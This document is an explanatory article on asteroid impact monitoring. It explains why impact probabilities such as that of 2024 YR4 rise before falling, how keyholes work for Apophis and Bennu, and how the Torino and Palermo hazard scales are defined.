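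Poor data alone would be unlikely to remove a real impactor from the risk lists. Even if an asteroid like 2024 YR4 could be anywhere on its four-year (34,980-hour) orbit, its chance of arriving in a 0.175-hour impact window would be 0.175/34,980, or 5 in a million. That is well above Sentry-II's limit of 3 in 10 million. The argument is weaker when the distance between the orbits is also uncertain, because many of the possible orbits then miss the Earth whatever the arrival time.

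As a remedy, Balch and colleagues propose drawing an uncertainty ellipsoid around each satellite and moving one of the satellites whenever the ellipsoids overlap. With four-sigma ellipsoids, this would limit collisions to 0.23% of encounters in the long run. Sentry-II publishes a similar measure for asteroids, the number of sigmas between the nominal orbit and the one that hits. For a possible impact of 2008 JL3 in early May 2027, it was only 0.12, so an orbit that hits the Earth fitted the seven days of observations almost as well as the best orbit, yet the impact probability was 1 in 6,700. An overlap rule would put this case in the same class as 2024 YR4 at its peak, when its impact probability was 200 times higher, so the rule could not help astronomers decide which asteroid needs a large telescope first.

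Balch and colleagues acknowledge that an overlap shows only that a collision is plausible, and that operators who still have several days should usually gather more data before moving a satellite. They also acknowledge that their theorem does not settle the dispute between frequentists and Bayesians. For asteroids, *Completeness of Impact Monitoring* says the lists are mainly meant to prompt more observations, to confirm a threat or, more often, to dismiss it.

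## Why the probability rises before it falls

As astronomers collect more observations of an asteroid, its impact probability often rises for weeks and then falls almost to zero within days. For 2024 YR4, it rose from about 0.05% to 3.1% in seven weeks, then dropped to 0.004% in five days.

Suppose a prize is hidden in one of 100 boxes, one of which is red. The chance that the prize is in the red box is 1%. The prize stays where it is while somebody opens the other boxes one at a time. Each empty box raises the red box's chance, first to 1 in 99, then to 1 in 98, and after 68 empty boxes to 1 in 32, or 3.1%. If the prize turns up in the next box, the red box's chance drops to zero.

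New observations rule out some of the asteroid's possible positions. While the Earth still lies within the remaining range, it takes up a larger share of that range, so the impact probability rises. ESA (2025) gave this explanation on 18 February 2025 and called the rise "an expected result". Once the observations rule out the positions around the Earth, the probability falls sharply.

### The height of the peak

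The one-dimensional formula for the impact probability, with w for the impact window, d for the offset and σ for the uncertainty in the arrival time, shows how high the peak should be:

P ≈ w/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−d²/2σ²)

As σ shrinks, the first factor grows and the second falls. To find the peak for a fixed offset, take the logarithm of P and set its derivative with respect to σ to zero:

−1/σ + d²/σ³ = 0, so σ = d

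The probability is therefore highest when the best estimate lies exactly one sigma from the window. Its value there is

P_peak = w/(d√(2π)) × e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.24 w/d

The impact probability peaks higher for an asteroid that will miss the window by less time. For a 10.5-minute window like that of 2024 YR4, the peak is 1% if the asteroid misses by about 4.2 hours. If the orbits meet closely enough for a collision, an asteroid that misses by less than this should normally pass 1% before its probability falls, provided telescopes can follow it for long enough.

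JPL's 2026 orbit has 2024 YR4 arriving 2 hours 56 minutes early. If the best estimate had been correct from the start and only σ had changed, the probability would have developed like this:

| Sigma of the arrival time | Impact probability |
|---|---|
| 11.7 hours | 0.58% |
| 5.9 hours | 1.1% |
| 2.9 hours | 1.4% |
| 1.5 hours | 0.64% |
| 1.0 hours | 0.08% |
| 0.73 hours | 0.003% |

As sigma shrinks, the probability rises slowly and then falls steeply. Cutting sigma from four times the offset to the offset itself raises the probability by a factor of 2.5, while cutting it by another factor of four lowers the probability about 450-fold.

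### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

The actual estimates followed the same pattern, but they peaked later and more than twice as high. The table gives JPL's figures for the Earth and, where NASA published them, for the Moon.

| Date | Earth impact | Moon impact |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | |
| 6 January 2025 | 0.14% | |
| 21 January | 0.55% | |
| 27 January | 1.2% | |
| 7 February | 2.3% | |
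| 18 February | 3.1% | |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
| 23 February | 0.004% | 1.7% |

Borzych gives the first December figure and the one for 21 January. The figures from 18 February onwards come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) announced the 0.004% probability, or 1 in 26,000.

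Micheli and colleagues report that nobody observed the asteroid from 9 to 15 February because the nearly full Moon made the sky too bright. Telescopes about two metres across had followed it until then. By the time the sky was dark again, the asteroid had faded so much that most observations needed larger telescopes.

According to Borzych, JPL obtained the 3.1% peak after adding only two new positions, one from the Nordic Optical Telescope in the Canary Islands and one from the Magdalena Ridge Observatory in New Mexico. ESA's estimate that day was 2.8% and NEODyS's was 2.3%. The Japanese space agency, which ran its own software, found similar but slightly lower probabilities throughout. That same evening, new positions from the Lowell Discovery Telescope in Arizona pointed to 2.5%. The rest of the fall came from observations with some of the largest telescopes on Earth, including the Very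 Large Telescope, Gemini and Keck.

The peak was higher than the fixed-offset formula predicts because the best estimate moved as sigma shrank. On 18 February the best estimate was only 1.3 hours from the impact window, less than half the offset that later observations established. For a 1.3-hour offset, the formula gives a peak of 3.3% at a sigma of 1.3 hours. Sigma that day was 1.6 hours, so the probability was already close to the highest value it could reach unless the best estimate moved closer to the window. The best estimate moved away instead and was 2.8 hours from the window five days later.

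In early January, the formula would have predicted the peak poorly. On 6 January the best estimate was 26.8 hours from the window, for which the formula gives a peak of only 0.16%. By 29 January the offset had shrunk to 1.3 hours, a shift of about 0.8 sigma, measured by the uncertainty on 6 January. The shift in late February was about 0.9 sigma. Shifts of this size are ordinary, since the true value lies more than one sigma from the best estimate nearly a third of the time. In 2026, Farnocchia and colleagues from the three monitoring systems called the orbit solution "remarkably stable". The probability rose while the Earth was in the core of the uncertainty region and fell as the Earth moved into its tail.

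The impact probability of an asteroid on course for the Earth would have risen similarly until mid-February. Even with the best estimate in the exact middle of the window, the probability would have been 4.4% on 18 February and only 9.7% on 23 February. It would have reached 50% when sigma fell to about eight minutes. The rise alone therefore could not show whether the asteroid would hit the Earth or narrowly miss it.

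### When the observations run out

The probability falls only if astronomers can keep observing the object. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* considers a hypothetical asteroid about ten metres across on the same orbit. Telescopes could have discovered it in December 2024, but it would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February, when its impact probability was above 1%. Without JWST, the probability would have stayed above 1% for years. The paper calls such objects "follow-up-limited", and new survey telescopes are expected to find many more of them.

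Better early data can also shorten the rise. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at JPL, told Borzych that the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could have observed 2024 YR4 after 30 December 2024 and would probably have removed it from the risk list early on. The Arecibo telescope collapsed in 2020. The other suitable radar, at Goldstone in California, could have reached the asteroid only until about 29 December, when astronomers were just beginning to notice it.

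### The Moon

The observations that ruled out an Earth impact by 2024 YR4 raised the chance that it would hit the Moon. An asteroid arriving about 2 hours 43 minutes early on 22 December 2032 would hit the Moon, and by 23 February 2025 the best estimate was that 2024 YR4 would arrive 2.8 hours early. The Moon is a much smaller target than the Earth, with an impact window of 99 seconds. With a sigma of 0.72 hours, the formula gives a lunar impact probability of 1.5%, close to NASA's 1.7%.

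JWST's observations in spring 2025 and the last ground-based ones cut sigma to about 14 minutes, and NASA's estimate rose to 4.3%. The formula gives 4.2%, and Wiegert and colleagues found 4.1% by simulation. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) reports a second simulation, in which 426 of 10,000 sample orbits (4.26%) hit the Moon.

Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for the next observations, but JWST was able to observe the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it passed in front of enough stars with accurately known positions. At the time, it was the faintest near-Earth asteroid anyone had detected. Three teams separately measured its position in the eight exposures, and their results agreed to within about 50 milliarcseconds. In the 26 February images, the asteroid was about 500 milliarcseconds from where it would have been if it were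 going to hit the Moon.

The new orbit has the asteroid passing 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, about 13 times the Moon's radius, with a standard deviation of 800 km. Deen and Lam's possible detections from 2016 separately give 22,001 km, with a margin of 49 km.

Sigma along the strip had shrunk to 720 km, so the range of positions that would lead to a lunar impact was 3.7 sigma wide. If the best estimate had been in the middle of that range, the impact probability would have jumped to about 93%. Before the observations, there was roughly a 4% chance that the probability would jump to a high value, and by far the most likely result was that it would fall to practically zero.

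### Why the rise is not a trend

A rise in the impact probability does not mean that it will keep rising. A reader commenting on the ESA (2025) page that tracked the asteroid calculated that the probability would be above 50% by 2032 if it kept growing at the same rate each month. Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) includes an editor's note that NASA cut the probability from a record 3.1% to 1.5% hours after the story appeared.

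Forecasts are well calibrated if about 1% of the asteroids given a 1% impact probability hit the Earth, and likewise for every other probability. A well-calibrated forecast equals the average of its possible future values. If astronomers knew that tomorrow's estimate would be higher on average, they should already have raised today's.

The boxes show how this fits with a rise that everybody expects. With 100 boxes closed, opening one has a 99% chance of raising the red box's probability to 1 in 99 and a 1% chance of lowering it to zero. The average is

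0.99 × 1/99 + 0.01 × 0 = 1/100

which is where it started. A small rise is very likely, and an unlikely but much larger fall balances it.

For the orbit of 29 January, suppose that new data cut sigma from 4.9 to 4.0 hours. The best estimate would then move by a random amount, with a standard deviation of √(4.9² − 4.0²) = 2.8 hours if the forecasts are well calibrated. The impact probability would rise in about 62% of cases, but to no more than 1.7%. In the other 38% it would fall, sometimes to a small fraction of its value. The average probability would still be 1.4%, the formula's value for that day. Farnocchia could therefore correctly tell NASA in January that the probability was likely to climb, even though the danger was no greater than the current figure.

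The same reasoning limits how likely the probability is to reach any higher value. Take 1,000 asteroids that each have a well-calibrated impact probability of 1.3%, so that about 13 of them will hit. Suppose that the probability for some of them later reaches 20%. One in five of that group must hit, and there are only 13 hits to share out, so the group can contain at most 65 asteroids, or 6.5% of the total. In general, the chance of ever reaching q from a present probability p is at most p/q:

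chance of reaching 20% from 1.3% ≤ 1.3/20 = 6.5%

The box example meets this limit exactly. The red box's chance rises from 1% to 20% if the first 95 boxes are empty, which happens 5% of the time. The chance that 2024 YR4's impact probability would rise from 1.3% to 3.1% was at most 42%, so its peak was not extraordinary.

Farnocchia showed IAWN simulations of this kind on 4 February 2025. They started from the orbit estimated at the time, assumed future positions accurate to 50 milliarcseconds, and traced how the impact probability might change until the asteroid faded in April. The slides show ten random cases and the nominal one, with a worst case above 20%. According to the slides, the probability would probably drop below 0.1%, but there was a "non-negligible" chance that a significant risk would remain.

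This agrees with the limit. If each random case has at most a 6.5% chance of passing 20%, the chance that at least one of ten does so is at most 49%. So one of the ten passing 20% is quite possible, although any particular case is unlikely to. On 22 January, Paul Chodas of JPL suggested that the probability could reach 4 or 5 percent before dropping to zero. JPL's estimate the day before was 0.55%, so the chance of it reaching 5% was at most 11%.

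One simulation that Borzych describes is harder to reconcile with the limit. Around the full Moon of mid-January, Farnocchia's chart showed a 70% chance that the impact probability would rise above 1%. In a well-calibrated forecast, that chance can be 70% only if the impact probability is already at least 0.7%, but JPL's estimate was 0.14% on 6 January and still 0.55% on 21 January. Borzych may have dated the chart too early, or the simulation may have started from a different orbit. Otherwise, the simulation overstated the chance of a further rise.

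### How listed objects ended

Other objects on the risk lists are at different stages of this rise and fall. ESA's *Newsletter March 2026* (2026) reports that 2026 CF3, which is about the size of the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, joined the list on 15 February and rose in the ratings until the end of the month. It then had a 1-in-1,400 chance of hitting the Earth in 2083. A smaller asteroid, 2026 CQ4, had a combined impact probability of about 1 in 80 over the next century. That fell to about 1 in 200 after observations with the Very Large Telescope, according to ESA's *Newsletter April 2026* (2026).

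Most objects that leave the lists are removed because new observations rule out every possible impact. ESA's *Objects removed from Risk List* counts 855 removals between the end of April 2022 and 17 November 2026. Follow-up has also become faster. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) reports that none of the objects that joined ESA's list in 2025 and were still on it at the end of the year had a high rating, and credits observing campaigns that start as soon as an object appears.

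NASA's *Removed Objects* defines a removed object as one whose possible impacts have all been eliminated, and ESA uses essentially the same rule. An asteroid heading for the Earth would stay on the list until it hit. The 855 removed objects are therefore all misses by definition, whether the impact probabilities were right or wrong, so the removals are not evidence that the probabilities are too high.

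Even without this selection, one would expect hardly any hits, because most of the probabilities are small. Among the ten objects that ESA removed between 7 and 17 November 2026, the highest probability was 1 in 52,910. Adding each object's highest probability gives a total of about 1 in 29,000. If the probabilities for such objects were ten times too high or too low, the record would almost certainly look the same.

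The large asteroids with the highest impact probabilities are more informative, but there are only two. Apophis and 2024 YR4 both reached about 3%, and neither will hit the Earth on the date in question. If 3% was the right figure, the chance that both would miss was 94%. If the true figure was 0.3%, that chance was 99%, and if it was 30%, the chance was 49%. So the two misses are some evidence that 3% was not a large underestimate, but almost no evidence about whether it was an overestimate.

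Objects spotted before they hit the Earth are generally only a few metres across, according to NASA's *Pre-Impact Detections*. Astronomers cannot always confirm whether a predicted impact happened. In 2026 they predicted that a small object, 2026 JN4, would hit the Earth, but bad weather prevented further observations before the predicted time. They later found two positions for it in the archive of a sky survey in California, which confirmed that it existed. When ESA's *Newsletter June 2026* (2026) appeared, nobody had found solid evidence that 2026 JN4 had entered the atmosphere, and ESA left it off its list of past impactors.

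## Keyholes and impacts on several possible dates

Risk lists often show several possible impact dates for one asteroid, years or decades apart. Asteroid 2024 YR4 had six between 2032 and 2074. Later dates usually depend on an earlier close pass, in which the Earth's gravity changes the asteroid's orbit and may put it on course to come back and hit. For that to happen, the asteroid has to pass through a keyhole, a small area on the target plane of the earlier encounter. Paul Chodas introduced the term in 1999.

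The uncertainty region is a long, thin strip on the target plane that shrinks as observations arrive. A keyhole is a small area of the same plane that the strip may cross. Its position and size depend on how the Earth and the object move, so they stay almost the same as astronomers collect more observations. If a strip 1,000 km long crosses a keyhole 1 km wide, the object will probably miss the keyhole, in which case the later impact will not happen.

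### How a close pass changes the period

An asteroid that arrives late crosses the target plane behind the Earth. The Earth pulls it forwards, so it gains energy, and its orbit becomes larger and takes longer to complete. An asteroid that arrives early crosses in front of the Earth, which pulls it back and shortens its period. The size of the change depends on where the asteroid crosses the plane.

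The approach speed U is the same before and after the encounter. Only the direction changes, so the angle θ between the asteroid's approach velocity and the Earth's motion becomes a new angle θ′. Valsecchi and colleagues give it as

cos θ′ = ((b² − c²) cos θ + 2cζ sin θ) / (b² + c²), with c = m/U²

Here m is the Earth's mass as a fraction of the Sun's, about 3 in a million. The length c, in au, is the impact parameter at which the encounter would turn the asteroid's path by 90 degrees. Replacing θ with θ′ in the earlier formula gives the new semi-major axis and therefore the new period.

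For 2024 YR4, c is about 2,270 km. In JPL's 2026 orbit, the asteroid arrives early at its 2032 encounter with the Earth, at a ζ of −280,610 km. By the formula, the encounter lowers cos θ from 0.454 to 0.440. This reduces the semi-major axis from 2.51 to 2.43 au and shortens the period by about 68 days, from 3.98 to 3.80 years.

Each kilometre along the strip changes the orbital period after the encounter by about 20 seconds. The position along the strip has a standard deviation of 720 km, which corresponds to only 27 seconds of arrival time in 2032 but makes the new period uncertain by about four hours.

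### The circles

If the asteroid's new period is k/h years, where k and h are whole numbers, it returns to the crossing point after h revolutions, which take exactly k years. Because k is a whole number, the Earth is back there too. This is a resonant return, and it falls on about the same day of the year as the first encounter.

In 2003 Valsecchi and colleagues showed that all the crossings that lead to one particular period lie close to a circle on the target plane. The equation comes from fixing θ′ in the formula above and rearranging it:

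ξ² + (ζ − D)² = R²

D = c sin θ / (cos θ′ − cos θ)

R = c sin θ′ / |cos θ′ − cos θ|

The circle has radius R, and its centre is on the ζ axis at a distance D from the Earth's centre. Each ratio of k to h has its own circle. The strip runs nearly parallel to the ζ axis, so it usually crosses a given circle twice or not at all.

A crossing on the circle only ensures that the two bodies return at the same time. For a collision, ξ at the return must also be smaller than the Earth's enlarged radius. The first encounter usually changes ξ very little, but the planets shift it over the following years. A keyhole is the short piece of the circle, or of a curve close to it, where ξ will be small enough for a collision on the later date.

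### Why keyholes are so narrow

A keyhole is the image of the enlarged Earth, traced back from the second target plane to the first. In the ξ direction the image keeps roughly the Earth's full width. In the ζ direction it is far narrower, because two asteroids that cross the first plane a kilometre apart leave with slightly different periods and drift further apart on every revolution. The keyhole therefore looks like a thin arc. Its width along the strip is

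width = chord across the enlarged Earth / stretching factor

where the stretching factor says how many kilometres on the second plane correspond to one kilometre on the first.

Valsecchi and colleagues calculated the keyholes for a possible impact by 1997 XF11 in 2040, one of the two later dates that Marsden had named. The 2028 target plane has two keyholes for that return. The stretching factor is between 2,200 and 2,600 for the one nearer the Earth and about 120 for the other. The enlarged Earth is about 16,600 km across for this asteroid, and dividing that by the stretching factors gives maximum keyhole widths of about 7 km and 140 km. A full numerical calculation gave a factor of 134 for the wider keyhole, within about 10% of the theoretical value.

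Keyholes are widest when an object passes far from the Earth and returns soon afterwards. Del Vigna, Roa and colleagues (2019), in *Yarkovsky effect detection and updated impact hazard assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid (410777)*, studied 2009 FD, which could pass the Earth in 2185 and hit it five years later, after four revolutions. The keyhole is 1.3 million km from the Earth's centre. The chord is about 13,750 km and the stretching factor is only 14.6, so the keyhole is 943 km wide.

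Its impact probability is nevertheless only about 5 in a billion, because it lies 4.8 sigma from the nominal orbit. The probability of passing through a keyhole is its width multiplied by the probability density at that place on the strip. In the tail of the bell curve, a small change in sigma changes this density greatly. JPL's estimate for the same impact was nearly three times the NEODyS estimate, because only JPL allowed for clock errors of one second.

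### Apophis and the 2036 keyhole

Three astronomers at Kitt Peak in Arizona discovered Apophis on 19 June 2004. They observed it again the next night, then lost it until an observer in Australia found it in December. *Yarkovsky-driven impact risk analysis for asteroid (99942) Apophis* (Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues, 2013) gives 2.7% as the highest impact probability that Sentry and NEODyS reported for April 2029.

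On 27 December, according to MIT's *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4*, Jeff Larsen and Anne Descour found very faint images of the asteroid from 15 March 2004 in the archive of the Spacewatch telescope near Tucson. The images lengthened the observed arc enough to rule out the 2029 impact. Radar from Arecibo in January 2005 improved the orbit estimate further. Apophis will pass about six Earth radii from the Earth's centre on 13 April 2029.

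A pass that close changes the orbit drastically, so ruling out an impact in 2029 did not settle whether Apophis could hit the Earth later. In *2004 MN4 keyholes*, Valsecchi, Milani and colleagues (2005) calculated keyholes for impacts in 2034, 2035, 2036 and 2037. The best known is for 13 April 2036. To return on that date, Apophis would have to complete six revolutions in seven years, a 7:6 resonance.

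Apophis now goes round the Sun in 324 days, and the 2029 encounter would have to lengthen this to 426 days. Valsecchi gives U as 0.184 and θ as 108.7 degrees, so c is about 13,300 km. The period of 7/6 years corresponds to a semi-major axis of 1.108 au and a θ′ of 80 degrees. The circle then has D = 25,400 km and R = 26,500 km. The strip of Apophis's possible positions lies at a ξ of about 9,500 km and crosses the circle at

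ζ = 25,400 + √(26,500² − 9,500²) ≈ 50,000 km

The full calculation by Farnocchia and colleagues puts the keyhole at 46,100 km. The formula's result is fairly close to this, considering that the formula treats the Earth's orbit as a circle.

The width follows from the change in the period. Near this point, crossing the plane 1 km further out makes the new period about 3.3 minutes shorter, which adds up to about 20 minutes over six revolutions. The Earth's effective radius for Apophis is 2.16 times its real radius, which gives an impact window of at most 16 minutes. The keyhole can therefore be at most

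16 minutes / 20 minutes per km = 0.8 km

wide. Farnocchia and colleagues found 616 metres. *Threat Characterization* describes what would happen at its edges. An Apophis that passed at the inner edge would return late and graze the trailing side of the Earth in 2036, and one at the outer edge would return early and graze the leading side.

*How selection and weighting of astrometric observations influence the impact probability* (2009) gives a much larger keyhole, about 4.6 km wide. The two figures may measure different things. The keyhole lies at a slant across the strip, so orbits drawn from the strip's whole width can lead to an impact over a wider range of distances from the Earth than orbits drawn only from its centre line.

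In mid-2005 one sigma along the strip was still about half an Earth radius, or 3,200 km. Even if the keyhole had been exactly at the centre of the strip, the probability of a 2036 impact would have been

0.616 / (3,200 × 2.507) = 0.000077

or about 1 in 13,000. The keyhole's narrowness also meant that a small push before 2029 could have prevented the impact.

### The other dates for Apophis

Farnocchia and colleagues found 20 keyholes on the 2029 target plane, between 3 centimetres and 616 metres wide. The corresponding impacts would happen between 2036 and 2105. Sixteen of them would fall between 11 and 15 April. The other four would fall on 15 or 16 October, because the asteroid's orbit also comes near the Earth's at a second place.

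Impacts on some of these dates required more than one intermediate encounter. In 2051 Apophis could have come back to within two Earth radii of the Earth's centre, but could not have hit the Earth. That second pass would have changed the orbit again, and a cluster of tiny keyholes for later impacts surrounded the point on the 2029 plane that led to the 2051 pass. The keyhole for the most likely impact, on 12 April 2068, was in this area.

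The 2068 keyhole was only 2.25 metres wide, but its probability was 1 in 440,000, about 320 times that of the 616-metre keyhole for 2036. The 2068 keyhole was more probable because it lay 212 km from the nominal position, in a region where Apophis was quite likely to pass, while the 2036 keyhole lay 1,544 km away.

The Yarkovsky effect caused most of the uncertainty, because nobody knew which way Apophis was spinning. The keyhole for 2036 lay far out in the tail of the distribution, and the impact probability for that year rose more than 400-fold when the team assumed a smaller and less certain diameter. The probability for 2068 fell by only a quarter.

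Radar observations in March 2021 ruled out an impact by Apophis in 2068, or at any other time for at least a hundred years. The Goldstone antenna in California sent the signals and the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia received the echoes. Together they measured the distance to Apophis to within about 150 metres when it was 17 million km away. According to JPL's *NASA Analysis* (2021), this reduced the uncertainty of its position in 2029 from hundreds of kilometres to a few. The shorter strip of possible positions contained no important keyhole.

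If the 2068 keyhole had been in the middle of a strip with a sigma of 3 km, the impact probability would have risen to about 1 in 3,300.

Apophis could now hit the Earth only if something pushed it off course. *On the sensitivity of Apophis' 2029 Earth approach to small asteroid impacts* (2024) considers a collision with a small asteroid before 2029. Apophis would have to shift by about 200 km on the target plane to reach the nearest important keyholes, and by about 1,500 km to reach those around the 2036 return.

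Radar observations can rule out several possible impact dates at once. ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) reports that Arecibo's observations of the asteroid 2020 NK1 on 31 July 2020 ruled out seven possible impacts between 2086 and 2101.

### Bennu: the day without the year

Bennu is an asteroid about 490 metres across that orbits the Sun every 1.2 years, or about five times in six years. It therefore came near the Earth in 1999, when it was discovered, and again in 2005 and 2011. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft studied it from December 2018, collected a sample in October 2020 and allowed astronomers to measure its distance from the Earth to within about two metres.

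Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues (2021), in *Ephemeris and hazard assessment for near-Earth asteroid (101955) Bennu based on OSIRIS-REx*, used these measurements to predict Bennu's path. They found that the Yarkovsky effect shrinks its semi-major axis by 284.6 ± 0.2 metres a year. Their model also included the gravity of 343 other asteroids.

Bennu will pass inside the Moon's orbit in September 2135. It cannot hit the Earth then, but the encounter will spread out its possible orbits. Researchers followed 10 million sample orbits from a week before that encounter to the year 2300, and 0.057% of them, or 1 in 1,750, hit the Earth. *The science from asteroid sample return missions* (2026) still gives this figure.

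The most likely date is 24 September 2182, with a probability of 1 in 2,700. Its keyhole on the 2135 plane is 4.9 km wide and lies 3,066 km from the best estimate. Sigma along the strip is 3,769 km, so the one-dimensional formula gives

P ≈ 4.9/(3,769 × 2.507) × exp(−3,066² / (2 × 3,769²)) = 0.00037

which is the same result. A 2193 keyhole is four times as wide, at 20 km, but it lies more than three sigma away and has a probability of only 1 in 62,500.

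The team lists 32 possible impacts with a probability of at least 1 in 2 million, in 20 different years from 2179 to 2213. Grouped by year, they are:

| Year | Listed impacts | Probability, per million | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2182 | 1 | 370 | 65% |
| 2187 | 4 | 87 | 15% |
| 2192 | 3 | 43 | 7.5% |
| 2193 | 3 | 20 | 3.6% |
| 2194 | 1 | 12 | 2.1% |
| All other years to 2300 | 20, and many smaller ones | 38 | 6.7% |

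If Bennu does hit the Earth before 2300, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will do so in a year other than 2182. But all 32 possible impact dates fall between 24 and 26 September. In years with several possible impacts, the times differ by about three hours at most, even though the asteroid would have reached the Earth by different paths. The possible impact in 2182 would occur at about 20:20 UTC.

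If Bennu hits the Earth, the probability distribution of its impact time is a series of narrow peaks, each a few minutes wide and separated by years. As with other asteroids, the place where the two orbits meet fixes the day of the year. The year itself depends on Bennu's orbital period after its close approach in 2135, which depends on where it passes the Earth during that approach. Astronomers know that point only to within several thousand kilometres.

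The spacecraft's data reduced the uncertainty for 2135 about 20-fold but did not lower the total risk. The earlier analysis, *Orbit and Bulk Density of the OSIRIS-REx Target Asteroid (101955) Bennu* (2014), found about 200 keyholes, from 1.6 metres to 54 km wide, and a total impact probability of 1 in 2,700 for the late 22nd century. The new data excluded 24 of the 26 keyholes wider than 1 km, but not the 2182 keyhole. The probability of an impact in 2182 rose from no higher than 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,700, because that keyhole now lay near the middle of a much shorter strip of possible positions.

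These figures depend somewhat on the model. With a simpler model of the Yarkovsky effect, the probability for 2182 could be as low as 1 in 4,000. Astronomers can next check the orbit by radar in 2037.

### How far ahead dates can be listed

The stretching between two encounters grows in proportion to time. Over successive encounters, the stretching factors multiply, so the total stretching grows exponentially, which mathematicians call chaos.

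Milani, Chesley and Valsecchi (1999), in *Close Approaches of Asteroid 1999 AN10*, traced such a sequence. Their *Global return analysis* gives the length to which one sigma of the line of variations would stretch at each encounter:

- At the August 2027 encounter, one sigma covers 0.071 au.
- At a possible return in August 2034, it covers 3.8 au, about 50 times as much.
- At a further return in August 2039, it covers 15,000 au, about 4,000 times as much again.

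Two orbits a ten-thousandth of a sigma apart would therefore be 1.5 au apart at the 2039 return. An impact was possible on that date, with a probability of about 1 in a billion.

Such returns are also hard to find. The team first placed 1,001 sample orbits along the line, 0.006 sigma apart. Where the stretching is 1,500 au per sigma, neighbouring samples would be a whole revolution apart, and a program could no longer determine what happens between them. The team judged this set reliable only up to about 200 au per sigma, so they added 2,001 closely spaced orbits where the stretching was greatest.

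The same multiplication explains Bennu's smallest keyholes. The Earth's enlarged diameter for Bennu is about 26,000 km, so the 4.9 km keyhole for 2182 corresponds to a stretching factor of about 5,000. For the 5-metre keyholes the factor is about 5 million, roughly what two successive encounters with factors of 2,200 would produce. Each return can lead to further returns, and Farnocchia and colleagues note that the pattern may be fractal, with denser sampling revealing ever smaller keyholes.

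No list of possible impact dates can therefore be complete. For a date at the Bennu table's lower limit of probability, only five of the 10 million sample orbits hit the Earth, so chance could easily change the estimated probability by half. A slightly less likely date would not appear in the table.

The total probability that Bennu will hit the Earth by 2300 is much more certain than the list of years in which it might. The 32 listed impacts account for about 97% of the total, and in the 2014 analysis the widest tenth of the keyholes contained nearly all of it. Astronomers can therefore give a useful total probability without identifying every possible year.

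## The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers use two scales to rate each object on the risk lists with a single number. The Torino scale runs in whole numbers from 0 to 10 and is meant for the public. The Palermo scale, which specialists use, can take any positive or negative value. Both combine the impact probability with the energy of the impact, but only the Palermo rating depends on how many years remain before the possible impact.

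### The Torino scale

In 1995, Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented a hazard index from 0 to 5. In Salon's *Why do the odds of asteroids hitting Earth keep fluctuating* (2025), he recalls that it "generated a lot of discussion, but not a lot of enthusiasm". Interest grew after astronomers announced that the asteroid 1999 AN10 might hit the Earth and then quickly retracted the prediction. Binzel's revised scale is named after Torino (Turin), Italy, where a workshop adopted it in June 1999. According to ESA, it was officially presented on 22 July at a United Nations conference in Vienna.

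NASA's *Torino Scale* gives the official wording of each level, shortened here:

| Level | Zone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | No chance of a collision, or effectively none, or an object that would burn up in the atmosphere |
| 1 | Green | A routine discovery; a collision is extremely unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow | A somewhat close pass; a collision is very unlikely |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision causing local destruction |
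| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision causing regional devastation |
| 5 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
| 6 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 7 | Orange | An unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe within a century |
| 8, 9, 10 | Red | A certain collision with local, regional or global effects |

Levels 3 and 4 both start at an impact probability of 1% and differ in impact energy. Objects less than about 20 metres across stay at level 0 whatever their probability, as Deen and Lam explain. Just above that size, level 1 starts at a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and the threshold falls as the size increases. The asteroid 2025 FA22, roughly a hundred metres across, reached level 1 with a probability of only 1 in 8,300.

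A small difference in probability can change the Torino level. When the monitoring systems first calculated an impact probability for 2024 YR4, at the end of December 2024, their results were within 20% of each other. Borzych records that Aegis and NEODyS put the asteroid at level 1, but CNEOS put it at level 0. CNEOS raised it to 1 on 29 December and to 3 on 27 January 2025, when the probability passed 1%. The asteroid was never at level 2, because for an object of that size the 1% line separates level 1 from level 3.

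Level 1 ratings occur two or three times a year, and higher ratings are very rare. Apophis received the highest rating so far, level 4, for less than a week in December 2004. 2024 YR4 was the first object rated level 3, according to ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025). The asteroid 2004 VD17 spent three months at level 2 in 2006.

### The rewording of 2005

The Torino scale has been reworded since it was introduced. Rayl (2005), in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*, reports that critics complained soon after 1999 that the scale was frightening people. Binzel blamed the wording. Level 1 had described "events meriting careful monitoring", which to astronomers meant only that somebody should keep tracking the object, but suggested to the public that scientists were worried. Level 1 became "a routine discovery", and Levels 2 to 4 changed from "meriting concern" to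 "meriting attention by astronomers".

The revision also advised the public and officials to pay attention to objects at levels 3 and 4 if the encounter is less than a decade away. The descriptions of levels 1 to 4 now include a statement that new observations will probably bring the rating back to 0. The way the levels are calculated did not change, so an object at level 3 before the revision would still have been at level 3 after it.

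### The Palermo scale

Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, proposed a second scale for specialists, who needed to rank many objects that were all at Torino 0. They named it after the city whose observatory discovered Ceres and where they first presented the scale. The rating of one possible impact is

PS = log₁₀(P / (f × T)), with f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

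where

- P is the probability of that impact,
- T is the number of years until its date,
- E is its energy in megatons (one megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT, or 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules),
- f is the background rate, the average number of impacts per year with at least that energy.

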